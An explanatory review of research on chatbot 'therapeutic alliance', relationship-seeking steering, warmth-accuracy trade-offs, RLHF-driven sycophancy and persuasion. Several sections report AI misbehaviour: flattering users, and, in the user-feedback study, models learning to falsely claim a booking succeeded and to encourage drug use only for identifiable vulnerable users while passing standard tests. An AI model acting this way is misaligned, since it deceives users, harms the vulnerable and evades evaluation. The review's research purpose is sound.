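Clare is a chatbot that talks to its users by phone. In *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025) recruited 527 people through online advertisements. After three to five days, 348 of them rated their alliance with Clare, and the average was 3.76. To qualify, they needed only one introductory call of about three to six minutes. Clare asks about problems and goals in that call, so users had some basis for rating the questionnaire's statements about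 goals. But the study had no comparison group, and only 21 people completed all eight weeks. Schäfer is affiliated with the company that makes Clare.

Schäfer and colleagues call this alliance strong, partly because the bond score exceeded 3.45, a threshold from research on group therapy. However, people give scores in this range very easily. Bauermann and Rief's participants averaged about 3.75 per statement after only watching a one-minute video of a therapist. Clare's score is almost the same, and Therabot's is lower after six hours of use. These groups are too different to rank, but an average of about 3.7 does not show that users have formed much of a bond with a chatbot.

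Lonelier people gave Clare higher scores (a correlation of 0.25), as did people with more anxiety and depression (0.37). Everyone was rating the same software, so these differences probably reflect the users more than Clare. People who badly need company may feel it more readily. If so, the people who bond most easily with a chatbot may also be the ones bad advice would hurt most.

University researchers have also found bonds, though not in everyone. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, asked 26 students to use Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each and interviewed them weekly. Eighteen reported a bond or a "light bond" with at least one of them. Some students preferred a chatbot that led the conversation, as Woebot did, and others preferred one that mostly listened. Whether the advice seemed to work also affected whether they bonded,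 so the quality of help may matter, although only the students judged that quality.

Many people now take their problems to general-purpose assistants. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed 349 Belgians who did this, most of them with ChatGPT. Alliance scores were associated with how much people used the chatbot, perhaps because feeling a bond leads people to use it more, or because using it more strengthens the bond. Of the 42 students in the survey who were or had been in therapy, 35 had not told their therapist about the chatbot.

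### A correlation inside a randomised trial

The largest trial so far tested Kai, a chatbot that works through ordinary messaging apps and offers exercises, check-ins and conversation. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen about two points more with Kai than in either other group, on a scale from 0 to 21. Depression had fallen about two points more with Kai than on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

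Students who felt a stronger alliance with Kai also improved more. The standardised coefficient was −0.58, so students whose alliance was one standard deviation higher had symptom scores 0.58 standard deviations lower, after allowing for the other variables in the model. The coefficient is about twice the size of the usual correlation between alliance and outcome in human therapy (0.278), though a model coefficient and a simple correlation are not directly comparable.

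The −0.58 should not be read as a causal effect, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers randomly assigned students to Kai, not to a strong or weak alliance with it. The strength of the alliance varied among students in the Kai group for reasons the researchers did not control. As in human therapy, the link could also be explained by early improvement, hopefulness, or the same person rating both the alliance and the symptoms.

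The statistical method, structural equation modelling, does not remove these problems. Researchers decide which variables may influence which others, and the software estimates the strength of each link. A strong link can appear even if the real influence runs the other way. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that the alliance was linked to improvement indirectly. In an HCPLive interview, *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani describes the path as running from alliance to engagement to improvement. That is plausible, but students who found Kai helpful would also have used it more.

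The randomised comparison between the groups gives some reason to doubt that warmth explains Kai's advantage. Shoshani told HCPLive that students rated Kai about as warm and competent as the human group therapists, yet anxiety fell more in the Kai group. Shoshani thinks Kai's constant availability may have made the difference. Group therapy was also a weak comparison here. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, reports that group therapy did no better than the waiting list at reducing anxiety, during a period of national stress in Israel.

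Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the trial, though it does not make the results wrong. Repeating it matters more because about 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. Kai, like Therabot, had human backup. A university release on EurekAlert! describes a support team that is available around the clock and receives an alert when the system detects signs of acute distress. Dolan adds that students who used Kai became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. That is harmless for a student who has recovered, but it could delay better treatment for one who likes Kai and is still ill.

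### What it means to agree with software

Some statements in the inventory make sense only if the other party can hold a view. Those about goals, as *MAGneT* (2025) paraphrases them, cover things like a shared understanding of which changes would benefit the client. *MAGneT* uses the inventory to score counselling sessions that AI agents generated. These sessions have no real client, so the scores cannot measure a person's experience of an alliance.

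Clinicians seem more reluctant than Clare's users to rate their alliance with an AI system. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), clinicians played patients in 120 text interviews with an AI system that was gathering information for a diagnosis. After 50 of the interviews, they marked every statement about the alliance "not applicable" because they thought it made little sense to rate things like collaboration on long-term goals after a single diagnostic interview. They were not real patients and may have known too much about what the inventory is for. But the people who rated Clare at 3.76 may have had only one short phone call with it, and many still gave high marks for agreement on goals.

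Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, argue that "alliance" is the wrong word for most relationships with chatbots. They propose "digital therapeutic nexus" instead, and divide it into three levels. At the informational level, the system supplies facts or instructions, such as steps for a breathing exercise. At the supportive level, it responds to feelings and offers suggestions but avoids confrontation. At the transformational level, it draws on the person's history, challenges them when appropriate, and notices and repairs ruptures in the relationship. Cadena and colleagues think current systems reach only the first two levels, and that researchers should measure an alliance only at the third.

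On this account, agreement on goals below that level is "goal mirroring". A chatbot might tell the man with panic attacks who wanted to stop leaving the house that protecting his peace of mind is a good goal, and offer to help him plan for it. He could then truthfully report that they agreed on what to work on. But the chatbot would have agreed to nearly anything he proposed, so its agreement is no evidence that the goal is good. In one comparison that Cadena and colleagues cite, raters found chatbots' replies more empathetic than therapists', while therapists asked more clarifying questions and more often explored the person's unhelpful patterns.

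The argument goes too far in requiring earlier disagreement for real agreement. A client who wants to sleep better can agree on that goal with a therapist in the first minute. Whether the agreement is real depends on whether the therapist would have objected to a bad goal, even if the client never proposes one. The claim that current systems avoid challenge is also too general. Clare, for example, uses Socratic questions to get people to examine their thoughts, although how well it does so is a separate question.

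If researchers measured the alliance only with systems that challenge their users, they could not find out whether it predicts recovery less well with systems that flatter them. They would do better to record the level and the alliance score for every system and compare. Cadena and colleagues' checklist for classifying systems is still untested across different kinds of therapy and patients.

In a more favourable review of AI chatbots and other digital tools, Malouin-Lachance (2025) sees potential for a digital alliance to reproduce the empathy, trust and collaboration of therapy. The disagreement is partly about words. Both sides accept that users feel something, and the feeling may help them even if "alliance" is the wrong name for it. But when a study reports that a chatbot's score matches a therapist's, readers are likely to assume the chatbot did what a therapist does, which the score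 cannot show.

### Whether the bond is projection

The statements about the bond raise a similar problem. One is about being cared for even after doing something the therapist disapproves of. When Clare's name replaces the therapist's, a user has to decide whether Clare disapproves of things. A high score might mean that the user believes Clare has feelings, or only that the user finds talking to Clare pleasant, and in either case most of the relationship may come from the user.

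*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on projection, though the researchers did not set out to study it. They had 492 German students spend 15 minutes online with a partner, taking turns to answer questions that were small talk for some students and more personal for others. Afterwards, the students picked one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their partner.

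Participants read answers that had been written in advance. Six people had written one set in a laboratory, and PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, had written the other in the role of six fictional students. None of the answers could respond to anything the participants wrote, yet participants in every condition felt closer to their partner by the end. Closeness increased about as much with real people's answers as with the AI's. People can therefore feel close to a partner that isn't responding to them, whether the partner is a person or a program.

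When participants believed that all the partners were human, they felt closer to the AI than to real people after the personal questions (4.48 against 3.85 out of 9). After small talk, they felt closer to the real people, though that difference was not statistically significant. The AI's personal answers contained more self-disclosure, which the researchers measured by counting words about the self, emotions and other people. Participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more (correlation of 0.24).

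But the AI had invented every memory and worry it shared. Confiding is some evidence of trust between people because the person who confides takes a risk, whereas a language model risks nothing by sharing such things.

Telling participants that their partner was an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72. The label had this effect whether a person or the AI had written the answers, with no significant difference between the two. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI also wrote shorter replies, perhaps because they were less motivated. Their closeness still rose by about one point during the conversation.

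The experiment used only six sets of answers from humans and six from the AI. The humans wrote theirs quickly for a stranger, so a close friend would presumably have done better. The experiment also cannot show whether closeness leads to trust. Kleinert and colleagues had planned to measure trust with a game in which participants could give money to their partner, but 47% gave the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse.

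### Changing how much an AI system seeks a relationship

A better way to find out what causes a bond is to change the system's behaviour while keeping everything else about it as constant as possible. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's open model Llama 3.1 in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Most of the researchers were at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute.

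A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. In the relationship-seeking replies, the AI used humour, expressed emotion, claimed personal experiences or showed investment in the user. A computer then adjusted the vector until adding it made such replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

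The number λ sets how strongly the model seeks a relationship with the user. At +1 the model sought one strongly, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers steered the model this way instead of giving it written instructions because users can get a model to abandon its instructions. In a simulated test, requests such as "act more like a tool" moved the instructed models by about 4 points on a ten-point scale and the steered model by less than 0.25.

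In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The researchers did not randomize people between these two groups, so comparisons between four weeks and a single session are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

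The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking model (a dose above zero) with those who used a relationship-avoiding one. All figures are points on a 0–100 scale.

| What participants reported | Difference with relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
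| Sadness that the conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People felt more understood by the model but did not find it more helpful. It was also no more capable, since most of its scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 2–5% of the normal model's. It was more sycophantic, however, so people may have liked it partly because it agreed with them more. In this trial, the researchers could strengthen the bond without improving the model, as one would expect if the bond is a lever for influence. But participants did distinguish, to some extent, between liking the model and finding it helpful.

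Kirk and colleagues' result for reliance is less clear than it looks. Their measure combined two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or advice that week. The first is closer to attachment than to reliant behaviour. The second does measure reliance, but the researchers did not check whether the advice was right.

People could easily tell whether the model remembered them, but memory did not make it more likeable or engaging. Even without memory, relationship-seeking models seemed 13 points more personalised than relationship-avoiding ones. The woman with the blood pressure tablets may think she likes her assistant because it remembers her daughter's exams, but its friendly manner matters more.

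### Why a moderate dose worked best

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, the strongest dose. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A model that claims to have had a childhood may put people off in a similar way. This explanation is a guess, but an earlier test with 297 people makes it unlikely that the strongest dose simply produced worse sentences.

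People dislike excessive friendliness, which gives them some protection against it. But a company that adjusted its model to please users would stop near the level of friendliness they like most, where attachment is also strongest. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model behaved like Llama at a dose of about 0.28, not far below the level users like most.

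### Liking less and wanting more

Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this split. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging participants found the model. They measured wanting mainly by how sad participants felt each week that their conversations were over.

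In the first session, people found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking models less engaging over time and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. People also felt less understood over the month. But their sadness at the end of the week increased, and it increased faster with relationship-seeking models.

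Companies often train models on people's preferences after short conversations, so they may be measuring friendliness when its appeal is strongest. An alliance score from the first week has the same weakness. Clare's users, for example, rated it within days, before most of them stopped using it.

The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking fell. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when the study was ending and people were about to lose the model for good. They may have felt just as attached a week earlier but had no reason to be sad yet. At the end, people could also choose to spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. They were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session, but they were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding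 ones.

For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern. When they compared relationship-seeking models and personal topics with relationship-avoiding models and policy, the estimate was one more for every 11 people. This is not a diagnosis of addiction, because the researchers counted anyone whose ratings moved in those directions, and feeling sadder when a study ends is very different from being unable to stop.

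### No gain in wellbeing

Relationship-seeking models put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, though this effect shrank over time. After four weeks, there was no detectable effect on emotional health (wellbeing, depression and anxiety combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection). If a bond with an AI system is good for people in itself, a month of it should have made some difference to these measures.

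People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than those who discussed policy (by 0.06 of a standard deviation). In a non-randomised comparison, they were no worse off than people who had only one session, so the conversations probably did not harm them. Instead, the policy group seems to have improved. One speculative explanation is that arguing about policy is more stimulating than going over one's problems every day.

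These results are compatible with the trials of Therabot and Kai, because those chatbots offered treatment to people in distress, whereas Kirk and colleagues gave a general-purpose model to a cross-section of adults, many of whom had little to recover from. A bond might still help by getting people to do exercises they would otherwise skip. Researchers could test this by using a steering vector to make a therapy chatbot friendlier, keeping the exercises the same, and checking whether patients who get the friendlier version do more of them and recover better.

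## Whether a warmer system is a more reliable one

Warmth is a reason to trust an AI system only if warm systems tend to be more accurate than cold ones. The largest experiment on this found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate.

### Retraining five models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five language models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and compared each with its original. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed GPT-4o to keep every fact unchanged, write as if to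 a trusted friend, and validate the user's feelings.

The researchers then tested the models on questions with checkable answers. The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four sets of questions, by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.4 points. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, most models will say the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm one might reply that it is fascinating how coughing can sometimes provide relief.

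The gap grew when users revealed more about themselves. When the question came with an expression of sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. The gap shrank to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration or deference toward the model, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. Warm models were also more sycophantic. The gap was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief along with the question, and 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion.

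The paper's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, which is above the average for plain questions and presumably describes particular models in the harder conditions. The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), gives it as 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes, which would be an increase relative to the original error rates. That relative increase was about 60% on average.

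For a user, the average effect is modest. Suppose an original model gets 80 questions out of 100 right and its warm version gets about 73 right. A user equally likely to be talking to either should be about 76% confident in an answer before noticing the tone and 73% confident after noticing that it is warm, so warmth here is weak evidence against the answer.

### Whether warmth or retraining did the damage

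Any retraining can make a model worse, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the effect. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

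The most important check was to retrain three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, and they made fewer errors than the warm versions in every condition. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to increase errors, but the increases were smaller and less consistent.

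The cold models show that the style of the training replies matters. But a cold style might improve accuracy, for instance by discouraging vague answers, and so hide damage from the retraining. To find out, researchers would need to retrain a model on the same conversations with the original replies.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this with three small models and about ten times as many conversations from the same source. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed after retraining on the unchanged replies and after retraining on warm ones.

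| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: unchanged / warm | Qwen3 8B: unchanged / warm | DeepSeek-R1: unchanged / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Common misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Medical knowledge | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Scores fell by an average of 6.3 points across the nine comparisons with the unchanged replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. So retraining lowered the scores in these models, and warmth didn't lower them further. Shi and colleagues think the models got worse because training on long, varied conversations prepares them poorly for single factual questions. The unchanged replies also came from older versions of ChatGPT, and a newer model may lose accuracy by imitating an older one.

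The two studies may not contradict each other. Shi and colleagues retrained only models with about 8 billion parameters, while Ibrahim and colleagues made cold versions only of their larger models. Small models may lose so much accuracy in any retraining that tone hardly matters. Retraining the larger models on unchanged replies would show how much of the 7.4 points is due to warmth.

Neither study shows that a carefully trained commercial model is less accurate because it is warm. Large developers can train for tone and accuracy together, with far more data. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every method of adding warmth reduces accuracy, but they expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to use simple retraining like theirs. Their rewritten replies validated users' feelings, so the experiment did not test a friendly style that readily tells people they are wrong.

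Warmth and accuracy might go together across the products people can choose from. Kirk and colleagues found that models released between 2023 and 2025 became steadily more relationship-seeking, and models also became more capable over those years. Someone who preferred the friendlier of two models might therefore often have picked the newer and more accurate one. But the release date would explain this, so the same preference would not help them pick the more accurate of two models of the same age.

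### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Shi and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the question. They collected 4,803 questions similar to those in their tests and had GPT-4o answer each one twice. One set of answers was warm throughout. The other was direct about mathematics and law, professional about medicine, warm when someone needed emotional support, and firm on questions that invited agreement with a mistake.

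Even training on uniformly warm answers did little harm to factual accuracy. Llama scored the same as before on trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge. Honesty suffered more on a test of whether a model pressed to mislead will contradict the belief it otherwise states. The three uniformly warm models lost 23, 9 and 13 points on this test. With matched tone, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20.

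Matching the tone did not reliably make the models more empathetic, and it left most of the sycophancy in place. On questions that forced Llama to choose between agreeing and disagreeing with a user's view, it disagreed only 3.7% of the time before training and 9.6% after. Shi and colleagues drew their training questions largely from the same collections as the tests, so some of the success may be due to practice on similar questions.

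In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues rewarded a model mainly for empathy. It became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. They tried this on only one model in a single training run, but the result still matters because companies commonly train models by rewarding them for what people like.

### How training on approval can reward agreement

Developers often improve a model by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, then adjust the main model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically how this can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a strong habit in the model, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

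The usual reward model turns choices into scores with this formula:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose that when a user is wrong, raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the mistake 60% of the time. The raters need not want flattery. Some may share the mistake, and others may find the correction rude. The agreeing answer then scores about 0.41 higher. If every agreeing answer has this advantage, training changes the model's behaviour as follows:

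new odds of agreeing = old odds × *e*^(β × 0.41)

Here β is how hard the developer pushes the model toward high scores. A model that agrees with 30% of users' mistakes before training would agree with 39% of them after training at a β of 1, 59% at 3, and 76% at 5. The raters' preference stays at 60% throughout, but a harder push makes the model give the slightly preferred kind of answer more often.

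The same formula shows when the danger is small. If raters preferred corrections, training would reduce agreement. If the model started out agreeing with only 1% of mistakes, a β of 3 would raise that to just 3%. In real training, however, answers of the same kind get different scores, and a few agreeing answers with very high scores can have a large effect when β is large.

Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that reward models often favour agreement, and that this bias changed the behaviour of the model being trained in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward score, just large enough to stop training from making sycophancy worse. To apply the penalty, a developer has to know when the user is wrong, which is easier to judge for trivia than for a quarrel with a friend.

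This explains how approval can produce sycophancy, but it doesn't explain everything Ibrahim and colleagues found, because they trained their models only to imitate warm text and used no ratings. In human writing, warm language may often appear where people avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns to write warmly may also learn to avoid contradicting people.

### How people rate flattering answers

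Approval training favours agreement only if people prefer being agreed with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with personal disputes in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

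They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. People who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

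They also rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the system's competence and integrity 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In the imagined disputes, the flattering answer was the worse one by the community's standard, so a company that used these ratings to choose between the two systems would have chosen the wrong one.

One of the experiments also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and personal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no clear effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but agreeing with them did. A company could therefore make a sycophantic model sound colder without making its advice on disputes any less harmful.

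The comparison was rather extreme, however. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers told the critical chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have marked it down for harshness and might have liked a tactful, balanced reply best. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so the flattering chatbot may sometimes have been right.

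The preprint also reports that participants called the flattering chatbot objective, fair or honest roughly as often as the critical one. People who believe they are getting an impartial view have little reason to discount the praise.

### Training on users' own ratings

Paid raters usually judge conversations between a model and someone else. A company can also collect ratings from its users through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. These ratings are free and plentiful, but they come from the people the model can influence.

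In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this kind of training, with language models playing the users. In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a flight and the booking system failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users who wanted to take drugs or steal approved of replies that encouraged them, so the model learned to do so.

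Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from details in the conversation. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else sensible advice. Its average behaviour therefore looked fine, and its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before the training.

Countermeasures helped only partly. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

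The models were small and the users were artificial, and the researchers had described the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent, so the results show what can happen rather than how often it does. The results are especially concerning for people who bond easily with AI systems, such as Clare's lonelier users. If such people also tend to approve of whatever a system tells them, training on their ratings could make the system worse for them alone.

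Real ratings show a milder version of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for cases that could weaken a user's judgement, for instance when Claude confirmed a far-fetched suspicion, declared a partner "toxic" or wrote every message in a courtship. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could seriously distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations.

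In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share of thumbs-up was above average when a conversation posed a moderate or severe risk to the user's judgement, and when there were signs that the user had come to believe something false. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, and many of those users expressed regret. Users seem to give lower ratings when they notice the harm, which is hard to do when the harm is a false belief they hold.

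People who rate conversations may differ from other users. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who seek reassurance might give more thumbs-up ratings whatever they are told.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude favoured replies that take over the user's judgement. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into giving such replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the best. The selected answers took over the user's judgement about as often as Claude's usual answers did. The reward model therefore did not reproduce any preference users had for such replies, but it did not reduce Claude's tendency to give them either.

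### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

Companies have replaced many of the models in these studies. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs between March and August 2025. Developers have known about the problem at least since OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering update that April, so newer models may well agree with users less, and the 49% figure should not be applied to them.

A single score would not show how much models have improved, because results depend on the test. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on model behaviour, describes a study by Kim and co-authors in which users disputed ten models' medical answers with increasing insistence. The models ranked differently than on an earlier sycophancy test, and how well they resisted the pressure depended on the clinical task.

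Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with Claude that could weaken users' judgement rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. They could not tell whether the models had changed or users had become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

### When warmth might improve the advice

Even if warmth makes a system slightly less accurate, it might still lead to better advice by getting people to say more. The woman with the blood pressure tablets, for example, told her assistant about her dizziness. A more accurate system could not have advised her on it if she hadn't mentioned it.

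How much more people would have to disclose to a warm assistant depends on how much warmth reduces its accuracy. Suppose a neutral assistant's advice is wrong 20% of the time when it has the important facts and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If 60% of users disclose those facts, its advice is wrong 32% of the time overall. If a warm version's error rate is 7.4 percentage points higher when it has the facts, about 80% of users would have to disclose them for it to do equally well.

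That is a large increase. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking models made people only slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts. But comfort differs from disclosure, and a small increase in comfort might lead someone to mention an embarrassing symptom. The break-even point also falls if the developer can add warmth with less loss of accuracy.

But people who open up about a problem are often upset about it, and the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did worst with sad users. If the gap is 11.9 points, as it was for sadness, rather than 7.4, about 99% of users would have to disclose the facts. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. A system meant to use what people confide therefore needs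 to be tested on questions from upset people that include the medical facts.

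## Whether rapport makes people easier to persuade

A warm system's mistakes do harm only when people act on them, so warmth adds to the harm in a second way if it also makes people more likely to follow the system. Salespeople have long believed that customers buy from people they like, and experiments partly support this. With AI systems, though, a few minutes of friendliness have made little difference to persuasion and have sometimes reduced it. Long relationships may have a different effect, but the evidence on them is weaker.

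### Liking and compliance between people

People are more likely to grant a request from someone they have begun to like, even slightly. In social psychology experiments, a short chat with a stranger or mere exposure to them made people more likely to do what the stranger then asked. One explanation is that people usually help their friends, so when they feel friendly toward a stranger, they take a mental shortcut and respond as they would to a friend.

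However, besides increasing liking, a chat may put people in a better mood or make it more awkward to refuse. Researchers can partly separate these effects by having someone else make the request. A good mood should help anyone who asks, but liking and awkwardness should both help only the person who chatted, so this test can't tell those two apart.

A better way to isolate the effect of liking is to create it directly. *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction* (1971) used standard laboratory techniques to make participants like or dislike a stranger, who then asked them for something. One such technique is to tell people that a stranger shares their opinions. But someone who agrees with us may also seem more sensible, so this technique may not isolate liking completely.

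Other influences can work without liking. Guadagno, Muscanell and colleagues (2013) found in *Social Influence Online* that social validation, or signs that others have already agreed, affected whether people complied with an online request.

Most of this research concerns favours. Liking someone is a good reason to do them a favour but not to believe what they say about medicines, and people may recognise this difference. Heppner and Claiborn describe a field study of counselling in which a counsellor's attractiveness did little to improve predictions of outcomes beyond what perceived expertness already predicted.

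### Making an AI system warmer

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested warmth and tailoring on 407 adults in the UK. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended a budget that set money aside for the risks. They approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again.

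The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. With some participants it was also warm, meaning it greeted them, praised their questions and used emojis. With others it drew analogies from their work or hobbies. The rest got both the warmth and the analogies, or neither.

The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made it about 7 points less persuasive, but the version with both was roughly as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent.

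The experiment shows that a friendly tone does not reliably help persuasion, but the 7-point difference does not show that it generally hurts. By the same estimates, adding warmth to tailored answers made them about 4 points more persuasive, so the average effect of warmth across both kinds of answer was close to zero. The warm answers were also easier to read, and after the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the effect of warmth alone was no longer statistically significant.

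The assistant's tone had no detectable effect on how much participants relied on it. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version, so even the plain version persuaded most of them to go against the experts. The scenario had no right answer, so the results can't show whether their decisions got better or worse.

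Participants who thought the assistant competent were more persuaded and more likely to reject the budget. It would be easy to conclude that warmth persuades by building trust, but for that to happen warmth has to raise trust in the first place:

effect of warmth through trust = effect of warmth on trust × link between trust and persuasion

Warmth had almost no effect on trust, so its indirect effect on persuasion through trust was also close to zero (−0.005 in standardised units, for trust in the assistant's competence). People who reported more emotional trust were persuaded slightly less, after controlling for perceived competence. Yazan and colleagues measured trust only after the decision, so people may have adjusted their trust to fit what they had decided.

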